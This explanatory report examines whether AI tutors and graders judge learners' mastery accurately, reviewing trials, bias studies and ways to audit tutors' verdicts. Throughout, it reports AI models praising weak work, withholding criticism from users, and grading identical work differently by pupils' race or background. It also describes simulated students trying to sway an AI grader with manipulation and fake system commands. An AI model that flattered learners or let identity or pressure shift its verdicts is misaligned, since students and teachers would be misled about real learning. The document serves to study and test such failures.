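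The models praised answers in their comments without inflating the marks to match. On average, Gemini's marks were almost the same as the instructors', DeepSeek's were about half a mark lower and Qwen's were 1.3 marks higher. A student who read only the comments could therefore think an answer was better than its mark indicated. The researchers detected praise by searching for words such as "correctly", so some of it may have been deserved credit for one part of a poor answer. The models had no information about what any student hoped for, so this was leniency rather than sycophancy. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes similar feedback on statistics exams, including a comment that began "Good work" and then described the answer as incomplete.

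### The same work from a different learner

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) kept the work the same and varied the description of the student, but they did not vary what the student wanted. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, to comment on 600 essays by eighth graders, and added one fact about the writer to each prompt. The models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or having a learning disability than to their counterparts. Comments for students described as unmotivated were enthusiastic, such as "I love this example!", while those for students described as motivated gave more precise suggestions.

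When the prompt described a student as failing to meet academic standards, the models wrote curter comments that focused on mistakes. They gave more praise to students described as high achievers. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name associated with a particular race or gender instead of an explicit label.

A pupil's identity can affect marks as well as the comments that Tan and colleagues studied. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same piece of writing differently depending on the pupil's race, social class and type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT awarded identical work 1 mark out of 2 for a "White" student and 0 for a "Black" student. A single pair of marks is weak evidence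 that identity caused the difference, because a model can mark the same work differently on two attempts.

A model may infer a learner's background without being told. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o could often tell from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. On some sets of essays, its marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Those essays may have been harder to mark, so the study can't show that recognising the writer's background caused the larger errors.

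This makes it more plausible that a learner's hopes could affect a verdict, since information irrelevant to the quality of the work evidently can. But a stereotype about a group and a wish to please an individual are different influences, and a model could be subject to only one of them.

### Do marks change under pressure?

Students who appeal a grade are pressing the marker to change it. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports 185 appeals over about 850 papers in one computing department. Staff reviewed the appeals with the help of language models, and the grade changed in 137 cases (74%). The models may have given way, but it is equally possible that the first marks were poor or that students appealed only when they had good grounds. Separating these explanations would require an independent marking of the same papers.

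Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tested more directly whether pressure changes marks. In their system, one copy of GPT-5.2 interviews a student by typed chat, while a second copy, which the student never interacts with, follows the conversation and marks it. The researchers had GPT-4o play eleven students taking an exam on an invented ecological method, so that no simulated student could know more than its instructions said. Six of the eleven tried to cheat, one through psychological manipulation, another by confidently making things up, and another by typing fake system commands. All six received the lowest grade.

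Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it passed this test, so the result shows what careful design can achieve rather than how a language model marks by default. The test was also easy in an important respect, because the six manipulative students knew nothing about the topic and the marker only had to avoid giving them credit. None of the eleven simulated students half understood the topic and pleaded for a pass. Such a learner is harder to judge because they have some real knowledge to exaggerate.

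The researchers then used the system in a course with eleven real students. After reviewing the transcripts, they concluded that the grading had to be tightened to credit only ideas that came from the student. In that exam, a learner could get credit for an idea the interviewer had supplied, even without pressing for it.

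## Does felt progress with AI tutors match measured learning?

In several trials of AI tutors, learners felt they had made more progress than tests showed, and good results in practice did not carry over to tests without help. An overgenerous verdict from a tutor can therefore do more harm, because learners may not notice that they still can't add fractions, for example, and the tutor's own records may not show it.

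### Why help feels like learning

In 2005, the psychologists Koriat and Bjork described one source of what they called illusions of competence. People often judge whether they have learned something while looking at the answer, but on a test they have to recall it without seeing it. Participants studied pairs of words and predicted whether they would recall the second word when shown only the first. They were especially overconfident about pairs that look obvious together but are hard to complete from the first word. For example, "cheese" and "cheddar" look equally well matched in either order, but "cheddar" makes most people think of cheese, while "cheese" makes few people think of cheddar.

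Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) connect this research with chatbots in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*. They argue that learners mistake an easy conversation for deep understanding, and may therefore rate highest the features that spare them effort. The fractions learner who reads that 1/2 + 1/3 is 3/6 + 2/6, and so 5/6, may find each step so natural that they feel they would have thought of it themselves. They can test that feeling only by trying a new problem, such as 2/3 + 1/4, without help.

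Weak learners may be the least likely to notice the difference between felt and measured progress. Kobler and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, in which students in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Part of this gap is statistical, because someone near the bottom of a scale has far more room to guess too high than too low. Still, a tutor that relies on such students to report a problem will often miss it.

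### Better practice, no better exams

The best-known trial of this kind took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then sat an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

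The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes used their notes and textbook. Other classes used GPT Base, a simple chatbot that ran on GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not answers. These are the average scores, with the chatbot classes adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades:

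| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. Neither chatbot group did better than the control group on the exam, though anyone who judged learning by practice scores would have put both well ahead.

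When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. To see whether these errors explained the harm, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The errors lowered practice scores sharply but had little further effect on the exam. The researchers concluded that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems themselves. A more accurate model might therefore do just as much harm if students used it in the same way.

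The students' impressions did not match their exam results. In surveys at the end of each session, those who had used GPT Base rated their performance and learning no lower than the control group rated its own. Those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam, though they had not. All of them had just taken the exam, so a test alone did not correct their impressions. But they could not see how other classes had done, and a student who struggles may conclude that the exam was hard.

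Students took this exam straight after practice, so it measured what they could do alone but not what they remembered later. The trial also covered only one school and one subject. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". The team thinks a tutor that takes more initiative might improve learning.

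### Confidence with and without learning

Kestin and colleagues got a much better result with a tutor for a Harvard physics course, in a trial published in 2025. One group of students took a lesson with the AI tutor at home while the other took an active-learning lesson in class, and the next week they swapped. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of the data, calls this a solid design because it allows each student's results with the tutor and in class to be compared. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated.

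In this case, what students felt was consistent with what they learned. The tutor's design may be part of the reason. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, the developers told it to keep its messages to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a step before it gave the answer. But two lessons can't show how a tutor affects a whole course, and Harvard physics students may be unusually willing to do the thinking that a tutor leaves to them. Feeling engaged is also different from believing that one has learned, and it was the latter that misled the students in Turkey.

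*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long comparison of two sections of a university course. One section could use AI, and the other, taught in the morning, could not. The students with AI did better on activities in class, but no better on supervised exams or in their final grades. They still reported feeling more confident and efficient, and were more inclined to keep using AI. The sections met at different times and may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about AI's effect on grades. It is better evidence that a teacher who asked students how well AI was working for them would have received a misleadingly good report.

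### What three right answers in a row are worth

Learners' impressions would matter less if tutors kept reliable records. Many tutoring programs record mastery after a run of right answers, but a large trial in Tennessee shows that such a run can mean little. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a practice program built for the research. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two topics, a version with or without an AI tutor, and one of two rules for moving on. The mastery rule required three right answers in a row. The looser rule let pupils move on after a few questions, whatever their results. About a week later, the pupils took a test with two questions on their own topic and two on the other.

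Among pupils without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who answered three questions in a row correctly on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points compared with the looser rule. Pupils under the mastery rule also answered 4.6 more questions and spent almost seven more minutes on the exercise. A week later, they did no better than pupils under the looser rule.

In the earlier knowledge tracing example, learners with a skill got 90% of questions right and those without it got 20%. By that rough guide, if the extra 28.7% of pupils had all acquired the skill and kept it for a week, the average score on the matching test question should have risen by about 20 points.

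Part of the shortfall probably comes from pupils under the looser rule who already had the skill and moved on before they could show it. Making them stay would add correct passes to the record without teaching them anything. But this can't be the main explanation. The mastery rule added 4.6 answers per pupil and only 1.2 of them were right, so most of the pupils it held back were struggling. They may have reached three right answers in a row by luck, by getting used to the type of question, or by learning something they had forgotten a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues could not tell these causes apart. The pupils who took the later test also differed somewhat between the two rules, which makes the comparison less exact.

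The AI tutor seems to have made the mastery rule more useful. When pupils made a mistake, the tutor led them through the solution in steps, while the version without AI displayed a worked solution. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next right answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them got the question matching the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% of pupils without the tutor. This difference could reasonably be due to chance (p = 0.065). However, the two groups did equally well on the corresponding question from the topic they had not practised, which supports a real effect because it suggests that the pupils with the tutor weren't simply better at tests.

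Even with the tutor, about 60% of pupils under the mastery rule got that question wrong. One question cannot show whether a particular pupil has mastered a skill, and some pupils never reached three in a row. But a school that treated NUMI's record as evidence of lasting mastery would have inferred a large improvement when there was none.

### When learners hardly use the tutor

AI tutors can also fail to help because learners ignore them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils gain about as much from practising on Khan Academy without AI, so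 Khanmigo may have added little.

Almost all the pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The typical pupil contacted the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A tutor has little chance to judge what a learner understands if the learner doesn't explain anything to it.

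A study of Goblins, another AI tutor for mathematics, looks more encouraging but is harder to interpret. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered Goblins to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the study, equated this difference with about three more months of learning.

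Pupils weren't randomly assigned to use Goblins more, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. Keen pupils may practise more and also do better on tests. The district also encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils, which could bias the result the other way. Comparing pupils with similar records may not fully remove either bias. The finding about usage is more secure. Half the pupils solved two problems a week, while Barshay gives 5% as a rule of thumb for how many pupils use educational software as recommended. But by the more common standard of half an hour a week, only 6% used Goblins enough.

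### A large loss at Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all students. In an autumn 2025 trial with 2,379 undergraduates, Jing Liu and his colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. It ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the AI tutor. When the comparison also included pairs of similar courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations and not significant at the 0.05 level. Within the same course, recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations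 lower in sections with access. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

These would be enormous effects, and the main objection is that few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to lower the average by 0.37, and their participation would have to fall by 6. That drop in grades would be larger than Bloom's two-sigma gain from tutoring, and for many users it would have to result from one session.

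The assistant could have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors answered fewer questions because they expected the assistant to answer them. Chance differences between instructors are a more ordinary explanation. The trial had many students but only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they mark and how many online activities they set. An instructor who sets few quizzes will have students with low recorded participation, whatever software they use. Random assignment would even out such differences among hundreds of instructors, but it can easily leave a large imbalance among 30.

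The trial also didn't test much tutoring. Bartanen notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer. The others left it in the default mode, which gives the answer directly. Liu and colleagues say that their results apply to the assistant as the university configured it, and that other AI tools available to students make the results harder to interpret. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study". In October 2026, the university was still withholding the assistant from general use.

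### How few studies measure learning

Trials like these are rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a collection of more than 800 papers as of October 2025 and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of school pupils in the United States, a gap the two Tennessee trials have since begun to fill. Across the 20 papers, AI improved people's work while they had access to it, but results were mixed once they had to work alone.

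Research on LLM tutors mostly examines the tutor, not the learner. Of the 88 studies in the audit by Adak and colleagues, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, for example by scoring the tutor's replies, but only the ten mentioned earlier measured what people had learned. Just 20 of the tutors kept an explicit estimate of what the learner knew. The other 68 did not, so researchers would have had no estimate to check even if they had tested the learners. Of the 20 tutors with an estimate, 14 used it to choose what to do next. Nine studies included an estimate of the learner's knowledge, a decision based on it, a stated teaching policy and some measured result, all of which are needed to trace a judgement to its consequences.

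Many developers judge their tutors by asking learners. Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers from a leading language-technology conference that had tried LLM systems with real students, and nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' reports of what they had learned. The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations in which students had rated each reply, and found that satisfaction was unrelated to their measures of whether students were using the chatbot to learn. Those measures are not test scores and depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what good use looks like. The trial in Turkey gives a stronger reason for doubt, because anyone relying on a survey there would have recommended GPT Tutor for an improvement that did not appear in the exam results.

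### Was flattery to blame?

None of these trials shows whether a flattering judgment of a student's understanding harms learning, because none changed the judgment while keeping everything else the same. In Turkey, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam, but asking for answers is enough to explain that. The GPT Tutor students' overconfidence is more suggestive because too much praise from the tutor could have caused it, but so could their practice scores, which were more than twice as high as the control group's. Bastani and colleagues kept the conversations, so someone could check how often the tutor told students that they had understood, and whether students who heard this most were the most overconfident. Even then, a correlation wouldn't show that the praise caused the overconfidence, since students who are doing well both hear more praise and feel more confident.

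Flattering judgments from the assistant are unlikely to have caused the lower grades at Maryland. Liu and colleagues found that about 74% of requests to it were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant could have praised students unprompted, but it had few occasions to judge their understanding. Pupils seldom wrote to Khanmigo, which would explain its small effect.

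The mastery rule in the NUMI trial comes closer to an experiment on inflated verdicts, because random assignment to the rule increased the number of pupils the program passed. Many of those passes did not reflect lasting skill, but pupils under the mastery rule did no worse on the later test than those under the looser rule. False passes could still be harmful, because the rule also gave pupils more practice, which could have hidden some harm, and a single lesson left little time for a false pass to affect later work.

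Denning and colleagues' study of generous grading by human teachers measured later learning and found a tiny loss. However, generous teachers may differ from strict ones in other ways. The study is also less direct evidence about AI tutors, because a course grade comes after the teaching has finished, while a tutor's verdict comes during the learning and can end it.

Researchers could isolate the effect of flattery by giving every learner the same problems, hints and explanations, and changing only what the tutor says afterwards. After the same result of 5/12, the tutor would tell half the learners that their method needs more work and the other half that they have nearly mastered it. Within each group, some learners would choose when to stop and others would do a fixed amount of practice. All of them would later take a test without the tutor. If the flattered learners did worse only when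 they could choose when to stop, the flattery must have led them to stop too soon. If they did worse even after equal practice, it must have affected something else, such as how carefully they read the next explanation. Because the study would deliberately mislead children, researchers would have to keep the deception short, correct it, and offer the missed practice afterwards.

Such an experiment might need a very large number of learners. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

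learners needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

A trial would need about 400 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the one from GPT Base, at the usual 0.05 threshold. To detect a loss of 0.02, like the one from generous grading, it would need about 40,000 in each group. A classroom trial that found no harm from flattery could therefore rule out a large effect on the next test, but not a small one that builds up over years of lessons.

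## How can a tutor's judgement be checked?

The most direct way to find out how many of a tutor's verdicts are false is to pick learners who, according to the tutor, have mastered a skill and give them an independent test, without help and preferably some weeks later. This takes far fewer learners than measuring the harm from false verdicts, which might take tens of thousands.

Suppose an AI tutor has recorded that several hundred pupils can add fractions with different denominators, and its developer claims that 95% of these verdicts are right. A school picks 50 of the pupils at random. Three weeks later, a teacher gives them five new sums on paper and requires four right answers to pass. If 35 pupils pass, the pass rate is 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true pass rates that fit this result reasonably well, is wide, from about 56% to 81%.

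The test makes mistakes too. Suppose it passes 90% of pupils who have the skill and fails 80% of those who lack it. A five-question test comes close to this if pupils with the skill slip on one question in ten and the others get half the questions right, perhaps with a faulty method that sometimes works. The pass rate then combines two groups:

pass rate = share with the skill × 0.90 + share without it × 0.20

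Solving for the share with the skill gives:

share with the skill = (pass rate + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)

For a pass rate of 0.70, this is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 71%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 100 such pupils, about 7 have the skill but fail, and about 6 lack it but pass. The interval widens to between 52% and 87%, still below the developer's 95%. If the developer's claim were true, about 43 of the 50 pupils should have passed, and 35 or fewer would pass in only about one in 500 samples.

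The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. Suppose the school had used a harder test, which 75% of pupils with the skill and 5% of those without it pass. The same 35 passes would imply that 93% of the pupils had the skill, close to what the developer claimed. A school can estimate these rates by trying the test on older pupils who use fractions easily and on younger ones who haven't learned them.

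A delayed test also counts forgetting as failure. To separate forgetting from false mastery, the school could randomly choose half the sample to take the test straight away and half to take it three weeks later. If 80% passed at once and 70% passed later, most of the later failures would probably reflect skills the pupils never had. Absences also make the pass rate uncertain. If ten of 60 chosen pupils missed the test and 35 of the other 50 passed, the pass rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 58% to 75%, and the absent pupils may well be weaker than the rest.

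This check takes some lesson time and about an hour of marking. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would require testing about 320 pupils. A school may already have suitable results from its end-of-unit tests, provided the tutor hasn't drilled pupils on the same questions. But testing only the pupils the tutor passed can't reveal whether others had mastered the material too, so the school would also need to test some of those the tutor held back.

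### Checking stated confidence

A tutor that gives a probability with each verdict can be checked in more detail. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the learners it calls 90% likely to pass a test should pass. Researchers usually group predictions by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration.

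Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a tutor could achieve it by giving every learner the average pass rate. The Brier score also rewards a tutor for telling learners apart:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so lower scores are better. Here is how three tutors would do if they had each predicted the results of the 50 pupils in the example:

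| Tutor's predictions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for all 50 pupils | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 70% for all 50 pupils | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 30 pupils, of whom 27 pass, and 40% for 20 pupils, of whom 8 pass | 0 | 0.15 |

The overconfident tutor scores worse than the 0.25 a tutor would get by saying 50% every time. The second tutor is perfectly calibrated but can't help a teacher decide who needs more practice. The third is just as well calibrated but much more useful, and its Brier score is lower.

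Language models tend to report high confidence whether or not they are right. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues asked seven open models to decide whether students' science answers met a marking criterion. The models were right in about 70% to 78% of cases, depending on the set of answers and the size of the model. But 86% of their confidence scores were above 0.8, counting together the confidence they reported and the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no".

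Asking a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 gave the lowest average calibration error, 0.17, compared with 0.24 for using the model's internal probabilities and 0.23 for asking for the decision five times and counting the votes. Among the models, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest error, at 0.10. These figures are for marking a single answer that the model can see. Judging mastery is harder because it means predicting how the learner will do on problems they have not yet tried.

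### The same work with different hopes

An independent test shows how often a tutor's verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't show why. A tutor could give the same 35 passes by misreading answers or by flattering learners. To isolate sycophancy, testers can show the tutor several copies of one transcript that differ only in what the learner hopes to hear.

In the fractions lesson, every copy of the transcript would contain the same problems and the same answer of 5/12. In one copy, the learner would add that it would be lovely to finish fractions tonight. In another, the learner would add nothing, and in a third, the learner would express doubt about moving on. The doubtful learner could say "I'm in no hurry to start algebra", which expresses little beyond a preference, whereas "I think I guessed" would also be evidence about understanding. Testers can also ask for two verdicts on the same transcript,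 one addressed to the learner and the other to a teacher.

The same work can't justify both "mastered" and "not yet". If the verdict shifts with the learner's hopes, the tutor is biased, even if nobody knows whether the learner has mastered the skill. Some shifts will be random, but those should go toward and against the learner's hopes about equally often.

Suppose testers run 200 transcripts, each in a hopeful and a neutral version. In 24 pairs only the hopeful learner passes, in 6 only the neutral one does, and in the other 170 the verdicts match. If hope made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests. The hopeful versions get 18 more passes than the neutral ones, which raises the pass rate by 9 percentage points.

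Testers should have the tutor choose from a fixed list of verdicts, such as "mastered", "not yet" and "not enough to tell". Otherwise, someone has to infer a verdict from a paragraph of encouragement, and a model used for this can distort the result. *FIGS* (2026), a study of how to measure sycophancy over several turns, re-marked one model's replies to users who had disputed its answers. An existing test flagged 93 of 400 exchanges as sycophantic with GPT-4o as the marker, but only 40 of the same exchanges with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In some cases the assistant had kept to a correct answer, but the marker rejected it because the wording or format differed from the reference.

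Paired transcripts need no pupils and little money, so a developer could run them on every new version of a tutor. But they can't detect leniency, because a tutor that accepts 5/12 from every pupil would give matching verdicts in all 200 pairs.

Nobody seems to have run this test on AI tutors' judgements of mastery. EduFrameTrap comes close, but it scores only whether the tutor corrects a factual error. The closest test that changes the audience comes from outside education. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 200 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first judged each post as a stranger's account, then received it as a message from the user.

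The models often withheld criticism when they were talking to the person concerned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of the critical judgements it had made about strangers, Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3%, and the other five fell in between. Changes from favourable to critical were much rarer, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude, though Claude had judged only about a dozen posts favourably.

Sycophancy may not explain all of this gap. The researchers asked the models to comment on the stranger's actions but sent the user's post without a question, and a model may reasonably not offer a judgement it wasn't asked for. A test of tutors should ask "Has this learner mastered the skill?" in both versions.

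Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of sycophancy on the same posts by a further 17 to 25 percentage points. Across the models, negative feelings such as loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Testers could therefore run the transcripts with and without a note that the learner is anxious. They should also watch for evasion, because models given this information often became non-committal instead of openly approving. A tutor might similarly switch from "not yet" to "not enough to tell" when a learner is upset.

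### A separate examiner

Developers who find such a bias can change the training reward. They can also keep the model that talks to the learner from giving the verdict, as Challen and Zilles did in their typed interviews. A second model can judge without having to keep a conversation pleasant. But the learner's pleading and the tutor's praise could still influence it if it reads the whole transcript, so it is safer to send it only the problems and the learner's own work.

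Knowledge tracing separates teaching from judging more strictly. The tutor can teach in any way, but the knowledge tracing model receives only right or wrong marks for answers the learner gave without help. For fraction sums, a simple program can mark the answers, and nothing else the learner says can affect the marks. The problems should come from a bank with known guess rates, because a tutor can otherwise raise the estimate just by choosing easy questions.

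Counting only unaided answers slows verdicts down. If a learner gave only three of a lesson's twelve answers unaided, the examiner must ignore the other nine, and the tutor has to set aside time for problems without hints. Someone also has to write the question bank and keep adding to it. A program can't mark a learner's explanation of why denominators must match as easily as it can mark a sum, so developers will probably need a language model to mark explanations.

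A separate examiner can still apply the wrong standard, and telling it to be strict doesn't reliably fix this. When Habibullah and colleagues gave 17 open models a "strict grader" instruction on a machine-learning exam, ten became less accurate, while the other seven became more accurate because they had been marking too generously. Comparing the examiner's marks with those of human markers works better. After extra training on about 3,900 marked examples from two exams, five small models agreed with the human markers at least as well as another person would. Instructions to be harsh then changed their average error by no more than 0.32 marks. The training examples came from the same exams as the test, so a school would need to check such an examiner again on new material.

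### What agreement is worth

Checking one model's verdicts with another is less effective when the two make the same mistakes. If two models were each wrong 20% of the time and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only 4% of cases. If they always made the same mistakes, both would be wrong in 20% of cases, and the second would never catch an error by the first. Models do share mistakes, as Cohn and colleagues found when three of them agreed with one another more than with people.

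Getting the same answer repeatedly from a model is even weaker evidence that the answer is right. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked models for each marking decision five times, all five answers agreed in 89.5% of cases. But the majority decision was right only about 69% to 78% of the time, so many of the unanimous decisions must have been wrong.

Human adjudication means that people judge the same cases separately, then settle their differences by going back to the evidence. In Cohn and colleagues' study, the two researchers each labelled 100 lesson segments alone, without seeing the models' answers, and wrote down a reason for every label. They then spent about 90 minutes discussing the 29 segments on which they disagreed, or about three minutes on each. Most of the work came earlier, when they spent two weeks labelling more than 500 examples while refining the definitions.

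The adjudicators had to justify each label from the transcript, so they could tell whether a disagreement came from careless reading or an unclear definition. Their final labels also provided a standard for checking the models' judgements. A school could do the same on a smaller scale by having two teachers judge 50 of a tutor's verdicts and discuss any they disagree on.

Disagreement between models can help people decide which cases to read first, as it did for EduFrameTrap. But people also need to read some cases where the models agree, because mistakes the models share would otherwise go unnoticed. Adjudicators who read a transcript can judge only whether the verdict fits the evidence in it, not whether the learner will be able to add fractions next week.

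### Verdicts that show their evidence

A tutor can make its verdicts easier to check by stating the evidence for them. Instead of "You've mastered fractions," it could say "On Tuesday, you correctly answered four out of five problems on adding fractions with different denominators, without hints, but you haven't tried any since," which a teacher can compare with the record. Developers should have the program fill in such details from stored answers, because a language model may get them wrong if it writes them itself.

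The tutor also needs to be able to say "not enough to tell". In selective prediction, a system gives a verdict only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case on. A teacher can review the uncertain cases, but it is easier for the tutor to set another problem.

Language models seem to flag insufficient evidence too rarely. In Cohn and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with 87% of the models' judgements that a transcript segment held too little evidence for a diagnosis. But the models identified only 40% of the segments that the researchers had put in that category. These judgements are therefore usually worth believing, but models may also give confident diagnoses based on very little evidence.

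How much work selective prediction saves depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated what share of marking decisions the models could handle alone if at most 10% of those decisions could be wrong. Based on the models' reported confidence, the larger ones could have handled 31% of decisions on a set of short science answers, 17% on a set about electric circuits, and 4% on long chemistry answers. The smaller models could have handled less than 10% on every set. Teachers would still have had to check most of the work.

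Knowledge tracing has a similar limitation. When Mitton and colleagues set aside the most uncertain 20% of their networks' predictions, those predictions were wrong about 1.5 times as often as the rest. For a network that is right 72% of the time overall, about 38% of the uncertain predictions and about 25% of the rest would be wrong. The method worked better on the hardest questions, where the uncertain predictions were wrong more than twice as often as the others.

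The networks set aside slightly fewer predictions about the weakest students (16% to 17%) than about students overall. Mitton and colleagues count this as a sign of fairness, because the system does not simply send weak students to a teacher. It could also mean that some weak students get less checking than they need. Measuring how often the system's verdicts on weak students are wrong would help decide between these readings.

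Developers should report how often a tutor gives a verdict as well as how often its verdicts are right, because a tutor can avoid being wrong by never giving one.

### Letting learners and teachers see the record

Some tutoring systems use an open learner model, which lets learners inspect what the software has recorded about them. An early example was Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor, which showed a bar for each skill. An open record lets a learner notice a mistake that nobody else would, such as credit for a sum that a friend worked out. A learner can also object to a missing pass. The right response is to set a new problem without help, since changing the record on request would bring back the pressure that the examiner was meant to escape.

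Open records work as a check only if people look at them and want them to be accurate. Learners who think they have understood may not question an entry that overrates them, and those racing to fill their progress bars, as pupils in one Pittsburgh classroom did, have a reason to leave it uncorrected. Teachers have less of a stake in any one entry, but with 30 pupils and dozens of skills each, they can read only a few. Listing the least certain judgements first would make better use of their time.

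### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" in education as high-risk. Companies that provide high-risk systems must, among other things, document how the systems work, state how accurate they are and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not apply this category to every tutor that decides whether a learner has mastered a skill.

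The draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course, from formative evaluation, which supports learning along the way. Only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation count as high-risk under this heading. The draft explicitly excludes intelligent tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and software that adjusts the difficulty of its material. It also excludes tools that students choose to use by themselves, unless those tools lead to a recognised credential.

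A tutor can become high-risk because of how teachers use its reports, even if the tutor itself doesn't change. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, describes a learning assistant that reports on pupils' strengths and weaknesses at the end of each unit. The assistant counts as high-risk because teachers also use these reports when deciding grades. A system that assesses whether a student is ready for a higher-level course falls under a separate high-risk heading.

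Most of the judgements discussed here would therefore fall outside the strictest rules, because they decide only what a learner practises next. The European Commission reasons that such systems don't usually make final decisions about anyone's education. But its draft guidelines also list "progression to more advanced content" among the uses of an evaluation, and a pupil whom a tutor wrongly moves on to algebra may do badly in a later exam that counts. Because the guidelines are still a draft, which systems the strictest rules cover could change.

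The rules for high-risk education systems are not due to apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for meeting the rules were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

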